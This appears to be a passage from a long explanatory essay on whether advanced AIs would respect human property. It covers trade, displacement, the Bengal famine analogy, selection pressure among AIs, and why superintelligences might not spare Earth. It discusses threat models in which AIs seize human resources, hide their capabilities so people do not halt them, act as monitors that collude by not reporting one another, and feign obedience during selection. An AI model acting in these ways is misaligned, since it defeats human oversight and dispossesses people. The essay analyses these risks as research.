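That number does not account for impatience. If an AI is impatient enough, no number of trades will be enough, although Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just raise the number required. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would therefore have to value next year's gains at about 80% or more of today's, and one that traded once a year would have to value them at more than 99.94%. The gains from trade must therefore come quickly or be large compared with what an attack could seize.

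Even with these rights, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, so peace lasts only if each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help as a focal point, because granting rights would show AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that commerce reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment arguably supports Assadi at least as well, because it gave people a stake in peace through the assets they owned rather than through sales to the other side. Neither study involved groups as unequal as humans and a dominant group of AIs.

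Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs that need nothing from humans and could defeat them with almost no loss to themselves. Giving such AIs rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to fit this description, because comparative advantage could keep human work worth buying and losing humans could destroy what the AI wanted. But they accept that an AI short of energy would rather seize the power supply than feed human workers. And if humans had only their resources to sell, trade would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought those resources.

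Rights could also help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore protect an AI's contracts and property only as long as it did not increase its ability to harm humans. They would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They argue that property makes such rules enforceable, because an AI that owns property could lose it for breaking them.

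### How Assadi's argument differs

In Assadi's account, AIs leave human property alone to protect their dealings with one another, so humans could live entirely on rent and dividends even if their work were worth nothing. His argument requires many AIs that can't fully trust each other. Salib and Goldstein instead treat all AIs as a single player, and think this may accurately describe the first AIs able to do most human work.

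| | AIs act as one | AIs can't fully trust one another |
|---|---|---|
| Human work is worth buying | Salib and Goldstein's argument applies | Both arguments apply |
| Human work is not worth buying | Neither argument applies | Assadi's argument applies |

A dominant group that acted as one and had no use for human workers would therefore have neither reason to respect human property.

Assadi also expects property rights to change what AIs want, whereas Salib and Goldstein take AIs' goals as given. If AIs could demand wages, a company would recover the cost of training them only if they chose to hand over some of their pay, so it would have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that shared its aims. On AXRP, Filan objected that a company able to do this could make its AIs do whatever it liked, and would not need to give them property rights to keep people safe. Assadi thinks that the first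 AIs will probably be easy to align but that the values of later ones may drift, and that property rights would matter most then. If companies became unwilling to build AIs, he would let them keep a share of each AI's earnings. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Can an AI own property in 2026?

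No country is known to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein, who write mainly about the United States, explain that AI systems have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are, and belong to whoever creates them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to the humanoid robot Sophia in 2017, but this is not known to have let Sophia own anything.

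AI agents can control assets without owning them. A company can let an agent manage its bank account, and an agent with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. But the money legally belongs to a person or a company, and a court would help the owner take it back. AIs therefore have no property of their own to protect yet, so neither argument gives today's agents a reason to respect anyone else's.

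### What would show who is right?

If governments do let AIs own property, whether AIs respect human property will depend largely on how they hold their own. If they owned shares in the same companies as humans, under the same courts, they could hardly cancel human titles without casting doubt on their own, which would support Assadi's argument. But they could cancel human titles with much less risk if they kept their assets in a separate register and had other AIs settle their disputes.

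A more direct test would be how AIs treat another AI that has cheated a human. If they refused to deal with it or demanded payment in advance, they would be treating it as a thief. If they kept trading with it as before, that would suggest they see taking from humans the way people see taking eggs from hens. The test would be most informative where human courts were too weak to punish the cheat, because the AIs would then be acting for their own reasons.

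How newer AIs treat the savings of obsolete ones would also be evidence. If they left those savings alone, they would probably be afraid of losing their own next, which would give human savers some reassurance. Assadi's argument would be weaker if AIs could reliably check one another's intentions, or if a single AI pulled far ahead of the rest. Alliances between humans and AIs against other AIs would support it.

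## Could humans lose what they hold without anyone setting out to take it?

AIs could honor every deed and bank account and still leave people without food or clean water. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described an AI that neither hates nor loves the reader, adding that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An AI that needed those atoms would take them on purpose, not as a side effect, much as loggers cut down trees without hating them.

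A loss is expropriation if the agent's plan depends on getting what someone else holds without their consent, as when an AI seizes a farmer's field for solar panels. A loss that does nothing for the agent is displacement. For example, if waste heat from the AI's power plants ruined the farmer's harvest, the AI would have produced just as much electricity had the field been empty.

| | Expropriation | Displacement |
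|---|---|---|
| Intent | To get what someone else holds | To get something else, with the loss as a by-product |
| Warning signs | Threats, new confiscation laws, first seizures | Rising rents and food prices, worsening air, steady sales of land |
| Who is responsible | Whoever took it or gave the order | Often many buyers or polluters, some of whom broke no law |
| What would prevent it | Courts and the means to resist | Pollution limits, and income or assets that keep up with prices |

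*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies a gradual loss of control over AI as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. In its example, AI takes over jobs until people can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk would come late in the process, in making sure people's needs are met.

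Finding someone to hold responsible is also harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity, the "A-corp", through which AI agents could own property and be sued. This would help a town find out whose data center had poisoned its river, but it would do little for a family that could no longer afford bread, because every buyer who had bid up the price of wheat might have acted lawfully.

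### When others bid up the price of food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen used the 1943 famine in Bengal, then part of British India, to show how people can starve while property law is upheld. He argued that survival depends on a person's *entitlement*, meaning everything they can lawfully obtain with what they own, including their labor. A farmer who grows rice can eat it, but a farm laborer has to exchange work for rice and may starve if the same work buys much less of it, even when rice is plentiful.

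In December 1942, a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) sold wholesale in Calcutta for 13 or 14 rupees. By August 1943, it cost 37 rupees, so a laborer whose wage had not changed could buy little more than a third as much. War spending had raised incomes in the city, and employers and the government supplied many city workers with cheap rice, which left less for the countryside. Two to three million people died. Farm laborers, fishermen and craftsmen were among the worst affected, while farmers who grew their own rice generally did better.

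Sen estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. He noted that people died in front of full food shops that the state was protecting.

City workers who bought rice were not trying to starve anyone, but some of the harm came from deliberate policy. In 1942, the authorities feared a Japanese invasion, so they removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed boats that fishermen and traders needed.

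Sen's critics think he underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on poor crop statistics. The historian Mark Tauger pointed to a fungal disease that badly damaged the 1942 rice crop. Another historian, Cormac Ó Gráda, also thinks the shortage was real and puts much of the blame on the wartime government for not bringing in enough food.

Both sides can agree that what people owned strongly affected who starved, but they disagree about what would have helped. Giving money to the poor could have saved most of them if there was almost enough rice. If there was a serious shortage, money alone would have pushed the price up further, and Bengal would have needed imports. AI agents that covered farmland with solar panels would reduce the food supply, so the critics' account may be the better guide to their effects.

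The famine also turned landowners into laborers. A survey led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis found that nearly 1.6 million families, about a quarter of those with rice land, sold or mortgaged some or all of it. About 260,000 of these families were left with none. The sales could be valid, but they left these families less able to survive the next rise in prices.

### Would people's investments protect them?

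*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something similar could happen to most people without any AI seeking power. Economies now serve people largely because people do the work and spend the wages. If AIs did the work, they might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities could become unaffordable even as total output grew. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers paid better. Some goods, such as entertainment, could still become very cheap.

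The forum post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from newly built AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. The post therefore predicts that wealth will become concentrated among a few people but remain human-owned. Rob Wiblin made a similar point when he interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, saying that humans as a group do not lose income if they own all the AIs.

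This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would be dispossessed, but it offers little to people with no investments. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US inequality figures on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. The people bidding up the price of land could be the owners of AI companies, in which case human tenants would be outbid by other humans.

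The post also describes how even investors might lose out. To keep up with competitors, they might have to use AIs that spent over 99% of their earnings on their own aims and returned the rest, though the investors would still own the AIs on paper. This could continue only if most people stopped minding it. The author thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely, because changes of that size often happen as an older generation dies off, and the author doesn't expect that here.

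In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but none that slows it, and so describe a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organize, and fear of AI may cause major conflict before AI itself does much harm.

The Bengal famine shows that resistance can come too late or be too weak. But Bengalis lived under colonial rule in wartime and had little power over their government. Sen later argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, which supports Jedlička's argument. How well people could protect themselves from AI agents would depend on whether governments still answered to voters.

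### When production spoils air, water or climate

People can also lose land to heat, even if nobody buys it. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If AI agents raised this a hundredfold with nuclear or fusion power, nearly all of the energy would end up as heat, adding about 4 watts per square meter averaged over the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause roughly the same extra heating. If energy use doubled every five years, it would reach that level in about 33 years. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway.

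The agents would have no use for the heat, but removing it might take resources, and machines can run at temperatures that would kill a wheat crop.

The harm people have done to other species suggests how damaging side effects can be. Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, combined studies that compared the causes of recent losses. Overall, changes in how people use land and sea did the most damage, followed by direct exploitation, which includes hunting, fishing and logging, and then pollution. In the oceans, exploitation and climate change did the most damage.

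The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity, attributed roughly 30% of the impact on biodiversity to changes in land and sea use and 23% to direct exploitation. Most of the rest came from pollution, climate change and species that people moved to new places. Side effects of human activity therefore did about three times as much damage as direct exploitation. The underlying studies also track changes in habitats and in which species live together, so these shares do not measure how many animals died from each cause.

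Animals can't refuse an offer for their habitat, take a polluter to court or vote, so the comparison can't show how well landowners would fare. But the law has sometimes protected animals when people sued on their behalf. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish, the snail darter. The next year, Congress exempted the dam from the law, and its builders completed it. Human owners could lose in the same way if AIs or their allies controlled the legislature.

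How much a lawsuit over pollution protects an owner depends on what the court orders. If it forbids the pollution, the polluter has to buy the owner's consent to continue, which is a trade. If it only awards damages, the polluter can continue without consent.

In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbors of a cement plant near Albany sued over dust and vibration. The trial court put the permanent damage to their property at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant. New York's highest court compared the two figures and let the plant keep running as long as the company paid for the damage, so the neighbors could no longer refuse to put up with the pollution in exchange for money.

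A court that weighed costs in this way would side with AI agents more often as their output grew. Destroying a $1 million farm might be hard to justify for a factory worth $2 million but easy for one worth $2 billion, even though the farmer would lose the same amount in both cases.

### When people buy willingly

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers describe how people could lose their wealth by buying from AIs. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) give an example with two humans, here called Ann and Ben, and one AI. A single unit of money passes among the three, and whoever has it spends it.

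| Buyer | Value of buying from Ann | Value of buying from Ben | Value of buying from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 5 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

The AI does best by spending the money on its own services, so once it has the money, it never gives it back. Ann has the money first. If she buys from the AI, she gets 100 and never has anything to spend again. If she buys from Ben, she gets only 5, but Ben will then buy from her, and she can spend the money again two rounds later. With a discount factor of γ (gamma) per round, buying from Ben every time is worth:

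5 + 5γ² + 5γ⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − γ²)

This is more than 100 only if γ is above about 0.975. Yang and colleagues conclude that humans who are patient enough would buy only from each other, even though the AI offers Ann twenty times as much immediately.

The table uses the same numbers to show what happens if Ann is less patient. The last column gives the value to Ben, counted from Ann's first purchase, if she always buys from him.

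| γ | Ann always buys from Ben: value to Ann | Ann buys from the AI: value to Ann | Ann always buys from Ben: value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26 | 100 | 474 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 100 | 974 |
| 0.99 | 251 | 100 | 4,975 |

At 0.95, Ann gains about 49 by buying from the AI, and Ben loses 974. Ben would never buy from the AI himself, because Ann's services are worth more to him. He loses his income anyway, because Ann and the AI freely agree to a trade that he has no part in.

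Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a starker result by looking at average gains over the very long run. In their basic model, two agents each decide how to split their spending between the other's products and their own. They trade only if each gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the other's products as from its own.

An agent that spends only on itself keeps its money and collects whatever the other agent spends on its products. If the second agent spends everything on the first, the first can end up with all the money by buying nothing in return. If the first agent instead spends everything on the second, it holds only half the money on average, so each dollar has to bring it twice as much value to make up for this.

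Cai and colleagues then add two powerful AIs and two humans. Each AI offers any buyer more per dollar than either human does. In equilibrium, the AIs buy nothing from the humans. The humans buy nothing from the AIs either, because they would never earn the money back. The humans keep their wealth but gain nothing from the AIs' abilities. In Yang and colleagues' example, by contrast, an impatient buyer gets one large benefit and then has nothing.

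Both models fix the total amount of money and what a dollar buys. In a real economy, prices would change. If AIs collected dollars and never spent them on anything people had, people would have received the AIs' services for almost nothing, and a central bank could issue more dollars. Cai and colleagues leave modeling a growing money supply to future work.

The danger is greater if people pay with land or shares. Suppose a family sells a tenth of its original farm each year to pay for AI doctors and tutors. Each sale may be a good bargain, but after ten years the family has no farm and no rent from it. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether the income from assets goes to foreigners or to an AI that acts on its own.

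### Does it matter that the agent foresaw the loss?

An AI capable enough to displace millions of people would probably foresee that it would do so. English law lets a jury find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew the act was virtually certain to cause it. Defenders of the *doctrine of double effect* hold that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible if the good achieved is great enough, even when aiming at the same harm would not be. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intention usually does not settle whether an act is permissible.

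The victims' bargaining position does not depend on intention either, since in Mohseni's model being outbid for resources weakens it just as war does.

An agent's intentions still help to predict what it will do next. Suppose the townspeople respond to high electricity prices by building their own wind turbines. An AI that only wanted the dam's electricity would have no reason to interfere, but one that wanted the townspeople to become poor enough to sell their mine would try to stop them. Or suppose a cheap filter would clean the river. A modest fine could persuade an AI to install it if the AI gained nothing from the pollution, but not if it was polluting the river to drive down the price of farmland.

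That last plan uses pollution to expropriate the farms, even if the AI later pays the market price for each one. Displacement and expropriation therefore still differ when the AI foresees the harm, but the harm alone doesn't show which has happened. If an AI knew about the harm and refused an easy way to avoid it, its victims would have good reason to suspect expropriation.

Displacement could also become deliberate over time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud suggested that people might come to see keeping "legacy" humans alive as an irresponsible use of resources, because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. A government that accepted this argument might take people's land or income on principle.

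### What would protect people from displacement?

Stronger property rights would help people who already own enough, but Bengal's laborers starved even though no one violated the few rights they had. Growiec and colleagues compare policies for a world where AI can do all essential work but remains aligned with human interests. They expect an ever larger share of income to go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital, so they favor either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of these assets, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it.

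A yearly payment depends on governments continuing to make it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI would have little incentive to represent its citizens. *How to Count AIs* replies that people could still vote, and that taxing AIs might discourage work less than taxing people does, since AIs may not want leisure. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests making redistribution less dependent on yearly decisions. The state would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

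A ban on selling the investment would stop people from gradually trading it away. The United States provides evidence for such a rule. From 1887, the government divided many Indian reservations into individual plots, which owners could not sell for 25 years. A 1906 law let officials lift the restriction early. By 1934, when Congress ended the policy, some 27 million acres of these plots had passed out of Indigenous ownership, though some of that land was lost to fraud and unpaid taxes rather than sold willingly. But owners who can't sell their land also find it hard to borrow against it.

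The kind of asset people hold matters as much as whether they can sell it. A fund of shares in AI companies would pay more as AI output grew, but food prices might rise faster. A plot of farmland, or a legal claim to a fixed amount of food and energy, would protect its owner even if prices rose a hundredfold. The legal claim would work only if enough food was still grown, so a government might also have to reserve farmland and limit how much energy AI agents could use.

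Owning farmland does not protect people if pollution from AI agents poisons the river that waters it. Charging polluters gives the agents a reason to choose cleaner methods, but agents that became rich enough could treat the payments as a minor expense. A fixed limit on total pollution would keep the water usable however rich the agents became, as long as someone could still enforce the limit.

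## Does competition among AIs push them to claim what humans hold?

AI agents that leave farmland or clean water to people give up resources they could have used to grow. An AI that left people nothing might therefore outgrow one that left them plenty. Competition could then fill the world with AIs that claim everything, even if most AIs were generous at first.

This argument relies on *selection pressure*, the tendency of agents that gain and keep more resources to become more common. According to the argument, AIs vary in how much they leave to humans, and those that keep more can grow faster because they can buy more chips and power plants. Their successors inherit the trait because whoever builds the next AIs starts from the ones that did well.

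### From the stars to AI companies

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked out an early version of the argument as it applies to civilizations that spread between stars. Colonists land at a star, build up resources there and launch more ships, and whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. If colonists differ in what they value and nobody controls them, then after enough generations the frontier will belong to those who expand at the fastest pace anyone can sustain.

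In Hanson's model, frontier colonies that spend everything on expansion come to outnumber those that spend on anything else. Each frontier colony launches many ships, but on average only one survives to found a new colony. A colony that spent 1% of its resources on art would launch roughly 1% fewer ships, so it would average 0.99 successors instead of one. If its descendants did the same, the expected number of colonies in its line after 100 generations would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

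Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry would skip resources that took too long to exploit, so even this extreme race might leave a solar system like ours alone.

The model also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of a star before reaching it, whereas nearly all of the Earth's land already has an owner. Selection needs many generations to work, but *Space races* points out that civilizations that settle the universe in long jumps would go through only a few, so competition might shape them differently.

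Hendrycks (2023), an AI safety researcher, applies the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions. Later AIs can resemble earlier ones without being copies of them, since a company that imitates a rival's successful AI also passes on its traits.

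In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AIs not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it even if nobody wants an AI that harms people. Hendrycks compares this to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals. The killing spreads because the killers leave more offspring, not because lions are malicious.

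Hendrycks adds that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. That may be true of software, but an AI can't double its power plants as quickly as it can rewrite its code. How fast selection shifts resources depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes. A hundred rounds would take about two years at a week each, or a century at a year each.

### How far behind would a generous AI fall?

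Suppose three AIs each start with 100 units of resources, which grow by 10% in every round of reinvestment. The first AI keeps everything. The second gives people 1% of its resources at the end of each round, and the third gives them one unit each time. The table compares the second and third AIs' resources with the first's.

| Rounds | Gives 1% of its resources | Gives one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
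| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 90% |

The AI that gives 1% loses another 1% relative to its rival every round. The AI that gives one unit never falls more than 10% behind. After 100 rounds it has about 1.2 million units, so its one-unit gift is less than a millionth of what it owns.

For a fixed gift, the limit on the handicap is:

largest handicap = gift per round / (growth rate × starting resources)

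Here that is 1 / (0.1 × 100), or 10%. The gift has to be smaller than the AI's growth in the first round. An AI that started with only 10 units would give away everything it gained and never grow, so even a small fixed gift could ruin an AI that was just starting out.

People would also receive much less from a fixed gift. In round 100, the AI that gives 1% hands over about 5,100 units, while the other still hands over one. One unit might be enough to live on, but people would get no share of the growth.

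Giving people a percentage of its growth slows an AI much less than giving them the same percentage of its total resources. An AI that gave people 1% of what it gained in each round would grow by 9.9% per round instead of 10%. After 100 rounds, it would be 91% as large as a rival that started at the same size and gave nothing.

An AI could also give people a fixed amount now, reinvest the rest, and promise them a large share once the race was over, but this promise would run into the commitment problem.

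Even a 10% handicap could matter if the AIs fought. With a decisiveness of 4 in the conflict formula, an AI that put 90% as much effort into fighting as its rival would win only about 40% of the time.

### Can an AI that serves people copy its rivals?

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that human labor will eventually be uncompetitive, but he separates labor from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labor serves the parents' values. Similarly, AIs could do all the work while serving human aims.

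If so, an AI that serves people might be able to gain resources in all the ways a ruthless rival does, and differ only in how it finally uses them. This is called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants people to flourish could build the same power plants for decades.

Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds. An AI that cares about people has to keep them safe during the race, which gives it a weakness its rival doesn't have. It may also refuse to lie or steal.

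The case that worries him most is an AI that values growth for its own sake, which he compares to a locust. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An AI that wanted paperclips would gain from an agreement not to waste resources this way, because it could make paperclips from the resources saved. The locust-like AI would refuse, because it has no use for resources except to grow.

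Carlsmith proposes forbidding people to create such AIs, or stopping the AIs from growing, though he fears that anyone powerful enough to enforce this could become a tyrant. He also concedes that he chose the rival to make the problem hard, and that real competition might not produce such a rival.

Faster growth also doesn't always let an AI take what others hold. A commenter on the talk estimated about an 80% chance that whoever reaches resources in space first could defend them with little effort. If the same were true on Earth, an AI that protected a town could keep out rivals that had grown much larger. If attacking took less effort than defending, the AI would have to keep up with its rivals' growth.

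### When do AIs that leave nothing spread?

Penalties can remove the advantage of taking everything. In the selection part of Mohseni's model, some AIs leave humans a share *x* of their resources and others leave nothing. With probability *q*, monitors catch an AI that leaves nothing and confiscate a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. A court could impose the penalty, but so could developers who retire the AI or customers who abandon it.

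For each unit of resources, a generous AI keeps 1 − *x*. An AI that leaves nothing keeps 1 − σ*q* on average. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, those that leave nothing spread when:

1 − σq > 1 − x, which means σq < x

AIs that leave humans nothing spread when the expected penalty is smaller than the share that other AIs leave to humans. Suppose that share is 0.1, the chance of detection is 0.5 and the fraction confiscated is 0.4. The expected penalty is then 0.2, so an AI that leaves nothing keeps 0.8 while a generous one keeps 0.9, and the generous AIs spread. If the chance of detection fell to 0.2, the expected penalty would be only 0.08, and the AIs that leave nothing would spread instead because they would keep 0.92.

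Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AIs become more capable. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI would have a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its goals.

Detection could also fail because the monitors are themselves AIs. Let *z* be the fraction of the AI population that leaves nothing to humans. If those AIs don't report one another, the chance of detection falls from its starting value *q*₀ to *q*₀(1 − *z*). The two kinds of AI grow equally fast when σ*q*₀(1 − *z*) = *x*, which gives a tipping point at:

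z = 1 − x / (σq₀)

With the same numbers, this is 1 − 0.1 / 0.2, or half the population.

| AIs that leave nothing | Chance of detection | What they keep | What generous AIs keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

AIs that leave nothing die out if they start below the tipping point, but above it they take over the population because each new one makes the rest safer. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

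The tipping point also depends on how much the other AIs leave humans. AIs that leave nothing would need to make up only a tenth of the population to take over if the others left humans a share of 0.18, but nine tenths if the others left 0.02. A fixed amount of land and energy would therefore become easier to protect as the AIs' resources grew, because it would be a shrinking share of the total they held.

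AIs that care about people could also fail them by relying on one another to give. Mohseni proves that if several AIs care to different degrees, then in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The most caring AIs therefore grow slowest. Even one AI that cares too little will eventually reduce the human share to what people need to be as well off as before AI, or lower. The result assumes no penalties, so it shows what care alone could achieve.

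Mohseni also simulated selection while AI capability rose a thousandfold and AIs came to need humans less. At the start, 80% of the AIs were almost perfectly aligned with humans. With fast selection, average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level 29% of the way through the simulation, compared with three quarters of the way through when the mix of AIs stayed fixed. Mohseni chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the simulation isn't a forecast of when this would happen.

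### Who selects the AIs?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that his three conditions apply to pet dogs as well as wolves. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. The traits that spread depend on who controls reproduction. AI systems were still domesticated in this sense when Boudry and Friederich wrote, since people decided which ones to develop and release. Developers also redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from one another, which leaves less room for selection to build up traits through small changes.

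In Mohseni's model, a breeder is a monitor who can impose the largest possible penalty. If developers retire every AI they catch, the penalty σ is 1. With that penalty, if other AIs leave humans a tenth of their resources, a detection chance above 10% keeps AIs that leave humans nothing from spreading. This is the best case for the domestication reply, because it works even if developers miss most offenders.

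But developers have to want to catch them. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the most lethal AIs. The reply also offers little to people who have no say in the selection. A mining company would choose the AI that gets zinc most cheaply, and might not care if that AI pollutes a town's river. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that tamed AI would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

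An AI that understood how developers were selecting AIs might also pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with a motive to do this would already be selfish, so the pretense can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers ever managing to correct it. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks' account of how AIs become selfish, but it is less reassuring about AIs that become deceptive in some other way, which Boudry and Friederich agree could be catastrophic.

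They also agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry describes a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that similarly distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans control which AIs reproduce, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. The three researchers warn that evolving AIs could become dangerous long before they match human intelligence, but Boudry thinks the ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest.

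Even if AIs escaped human control, they might not evolve blindly, because they could plan their successors. Whether this helped people would depend on the AIs' goals.

### When AIs bid for human partners

Competition can also help people. In Thompson's example, people can flee to a rival AI, so each AI takes less from them so that they stay. AIs that need human work might similarly offer more for it.

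Mohseni considers several AIs that each want to work with the same human population, which can choose only one. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would produce 800 units alone, or 850 if it left humans 15% of the resources. A losing AI could do better than 800 by offering humans 16%, and the bidding would continue until the human share reached 20%, at which point the winner would be no better off than the losers.

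A single AI with nearly all the bargaining power might have offered people only 5%, so competition could benefit people greatly. But however many AIs bid, they won't pay more for human work than it adds. This limits the human share to 1 − θ, where θ is the AIs' independence. If θ is 0.95, the limit is 5%, and fully independent AIs would bid nothing.

People may not get even that much. Copies of one model, or AIs run by the same company, might bid as a single buyer. Humans might also undercut one another. If an AI can get the same zinc from any of several identical towns, each town will lower its price until selling leaves it no better off than not selling, however badly the AI needs zinc. The towns could avoid this by selling together.

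A small group that controls something AIs can't get elsewhere is in a much stronger position. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of people who control the supply of computing stay better off than before AI until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. To stay better off, everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about them at much lower levels of independence, partly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail.

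### When would competition help people?

The stronger effect of competition depends on whether an AI has more left to reinvest when it works with people or when it works alone. Suppose an AI could produce 1,000 units with all the resources and full human help, and a tenth of the resources is enough to keep people productive. The table compares an AI that leaves people that tenth with one that leaves them nothing. The last column combines Mohseni's two results by subtracting an expected penalty of 20%.

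| Independence | Works with people | Goes alone, no penalty | Goes alone, 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 900 | 800 | 640 |
| 0.95 | 900 | 950 | 760 |
| 1.00 | 900 | 1,000 | 800 |

At an independence of 0.8, selection favors the AI that works with people, even without a penalty. Above 0.9, it favors the AI that acts alone unless someone punishes that AI. To prevent this, the expected penalty must exceed about 5% at an independence of 0.95, and must exceed 10% at full independence.

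This comparison assumes that an AI can't get human help while leaving people less than a tenth. If people could keep working on less, an AI that left them less would outgrow both the others. People could prevent this only if they could see how each AI treated its partners and switch to one that treated them better.

A third condition is how well the AIs coordinate. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that whether our descendants use up their surroundings as fast as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate. If AIs agreed on how much each would leave to people and could enforce the agreement, they would not have to take more just to keep up with one another. But they would also not need to bid against one another for human work, so people would get whatever share the AIs had agreed to leave them.

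## Would AIs spare humans because it costs them so little?

Even if AIs agreed to leave people very little, that might be enough. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. Some optimists conclude that superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs far more capable than any human, would take what they want from the rest of the solar system and leave the Earth alone.

Yudkowsky answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the essay that contains the hot dog example. By his figures, the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. AIs could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*) and leave a gap to keep the Earth lit, which would reduce their energy supply by the same fraction.

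Keeping human bodies running would take even less. At 100 watts each, eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Crops store 1% or less of the light that falls on them, so growing people's food would take at least 100 times that much sunlight.

### Why a low price may not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that AIs would not spare humans merely because doing so would take little of their energy. He draws an analogy with Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH and had about $170 billion in 2024. The Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger who asks for it, because that would not serve any of his goals. Similarly, AIs that cared nothing for humans would gain nothing by letting that sunlight reach the Earth, and would have slightly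 less energy for everything else.

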